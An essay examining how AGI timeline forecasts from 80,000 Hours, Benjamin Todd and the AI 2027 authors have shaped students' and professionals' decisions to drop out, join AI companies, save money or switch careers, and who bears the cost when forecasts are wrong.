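On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to AGI, while keeping its existing advice online. Bowerman explained in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that the organisation considered AGI plausible by 2030. The version on the organisation's website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), instead says "within the next decade".

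The two wordings could lead a student to different decisions. Someone who began a five-year doctorate that autumn would finish in 2030, which is either about when AGI might arrive or several years before it, depending on the wording.

Todd made the technical argument that spring in "The Case for AGI by 2030", the first chapter of a new guide for people new to the subject. Some forum readers objected that he opened with predictions from the heads of AI companies, who profit from optimism. Todd answered that he wouldn't completely defer to the company heads or ignore them, and that his argument didn't depend on their predictions.

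He also said that, in his experience, the belief that powerful AI might come soon most often led people to take its risks more seriously. That is a good reason to start a guide with timelines, but it also means the guide is most likely to attract people who find an early date convincing.

80,000 Hours described its change of strategy as a bet that might turn out to be wrong. One forum user worried that 80,000 Hours would lose credibility if AI stopped improving before transforming society, and suggested a separate organisation for AI careers. Another wanted 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader work if AI had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a promise would protect people interested in other causes, but not people who had already changed careers.

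### Students who left

The best-documented departure is Alice Blair's. She enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore reported in 2025 that Blair was working as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to return.

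Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, gave Forbes an economic argument for dropping out of college. If AI is about to automate a student's career, he said, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six.

Jurkovic's argument depends heavily on when automation arrives. A year at university uses up a sixth of the time a student has left if automation is six years away, but only a fortieth if it is 40 years away. With 40 years left, even a small improvement in the student's remaining work would make up for the year. In the same article, Gary Marcus called AGI within five years extremely unlikely.

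Blair could have feared dying before graduation even if she thought AGI was unlikely by then, because even a 10% chance of death would be frightening. A four-year degree would have ended in 2027, while in summer 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was the end of 2029. Whether leaving was a good decision depends on what she could do outside university and how much worse it would have been to wait two years.

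No one appears to have published a count of students who have left university because of AGI. Landymore mentions many students dropping out to join AI start-ups, but counting those who expect to get rich alongside those who expect AGI to kill them would exaggerate the effect of AI safety forecasts.

### Joining a company, saving money and moving early

Short timelines strengthen the case for working at an AI company, because they make research on today's best systems more valuable and, as Lawsen noted, those systems are harder to study at a university. 80,000 Hours considered Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic probably the best companies for learning experimental safety research. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* described academics' limited computing power as only a medium-sized problem, because they can test many ideas on smaller models, although its writer often gave up on ideas for lack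 of computing power.

The main objection to working at AI companies is that the work may make AI more capable. Someone who joins because they expect AGI soon could help speed up its arrival. 80,000 Hours warned about this risk and told readers to consider each job carefully.

Todd expects AI to make wages less important and ownership of chips and robots more important, which is a reason to save and invest before that happens. Yet he also told an 80,000 Hours interviewer that there was little need to plan for a job that AI still couldn't do in 40 years. He reasoned that such a plan wouldn't help if AI caused a catastrophe, and that otherwise society would probably be rich enough to meet people's material needs.

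That reasoning leaves out the possibility that AI progress stalls, which Todd takes seriously. If it does stall, someone who stopped paying into a pension because of his argument would reach old age in an ordinary economy with too little money. Todd didn't recommend doing this, but a listener could easily draw that conclusion.

He did encourage people worried about AI to fund work on it now. He said METR had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff to do one or two of them in the next quarter.

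Todd has a personal reason to favour moving early. Around 2016, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 80,000 Hours told readers it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement instead, and now almost wishes he had followed the advice. Many people who followed it are now senior in non-profits, research teams or governments. But they had about ten years to get there, so their success doesn't show that someone with two or three years should rush.

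### The advice in 2026

Todd set out his latest guidance in a podcast interview published in May 2026, *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026). He asked listeners to consider three possibilities. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI by about 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop producing progress, leading to a plateau that could last several decades.

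He recommended that most people plan for a date slightly later than the shortest timeline. Work may have the most leverage if AI comes very soon, but a student who has just started university can do little by 2029. Established people should focus more on the early case, because a few more years of training would help them less.

Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where a person's growing ability crosses the falling leverage of the work, or more exactly, the year when ability multiplied by leverage is highest. If someone's ability is growing by 25% a year while leverage falls by 10%, waiting a year raises the product by 12.5% (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125). Once ability is growing by only 10% a year, waiting lowers the product by 1%.

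Todd said, for example, that someone with ten years' experience in government might be 10 or 100 times as able to help as a new graduate. But a graduate who started work at the time of the interview would not have ten years' experience until 2036, after the early 2030s date he gave for the middle possibility. They would get the full benefit only if AI progress stalled or took longer than he expected.

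For people who want to move quickly, 80,000 Hours promotes a three-month route:

1. Learn the main problems, views on timelines and organisations.
2. Choose a broad kind of work, such as research, policy, communications or operations.
3. Ask people in those organisations what would make a good applicant in three months' time.
4. Apply widely for jobs and fellowships, and complete a project that shows what you can do.

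Those who get no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill, in any field, and then try again.

An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken to hundreds of people says almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed similar steps. It is unclear from this how many people followed the same steps and didn't find work. One reader, a professional in her fifties who became interested through *AI 2027*, expected her search to take 6 to 12 months. How long someone can keep looking also depends on their savings.

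Todd gave this advice six months before METR's report led several forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He told most people not to act as if they had "three years or nothing", so his recommendation doesn't depend on choosing one date. Lawsen had similarly warned against planning around a median. Both men's advice should still help someone whose forecast turns out to be wrong, as long as they keep the option of changing course.

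### Who pays when the date is wrong?

Forecasts can change several times during a degree. Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later several times after *AI 2027* appeared, then earlier again in April 2026. Leaving university because of the original date would have been harder to reverse than the forecast, which he could correct by publishing an update. To return, a student would have had to apply for readmission, find money for fees and explain the gap.

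A student who had adopted his forecast date without the reasoning behind it would also have been unable to judge whether a new result mattered, and would have had to wait for him to announce a new date.

These decisions are riskier for people without savings, family support or the right to stay in the country after leaving a course. Forecasters and advisers risk their reputations, but they don't repay the student's lost income. Staying has drawbacks too. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes how its writer became unhappy and unproductive during a doctorate, and cites research suggesting that this is common.

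Fear of AGI can harm even people who don't change careers. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one user said they had taken about ten years to recover from despair, caused partly by learning about threats to humanity's survival, and were now happier and more productive. An *AI 2027* author wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" for his timelines to lengthen. But another participant said that moving their timelines five years earlier or 15 years later would hardly affect how hard they worked, and that their low moods had come mostly from other causes. Todd finds that doing what he can reduces his stress, though that may be little comfort to someone who has applied for dozens of jobs without success.

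No survey appears to have measured how many people changed their education or career because of AI timelines, or how many later regretted it. The public examples come mostly from people who found work in the field or felt able to discuss their distress, so they probably leave out many of those who fared worst.

A person can limit some of the damage by deciding in advance when to reconsider. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes making this decision before starting, which made it easier to leave later. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* likewise advises that starting a doctorate is sometimes worthwhile even without finishing it. Lawsen pointed out that dropping out of a doctorate is easier than getting into one. A student who is unsure about timelines therefore has reason to ask for a leave of absence before giving up a place.
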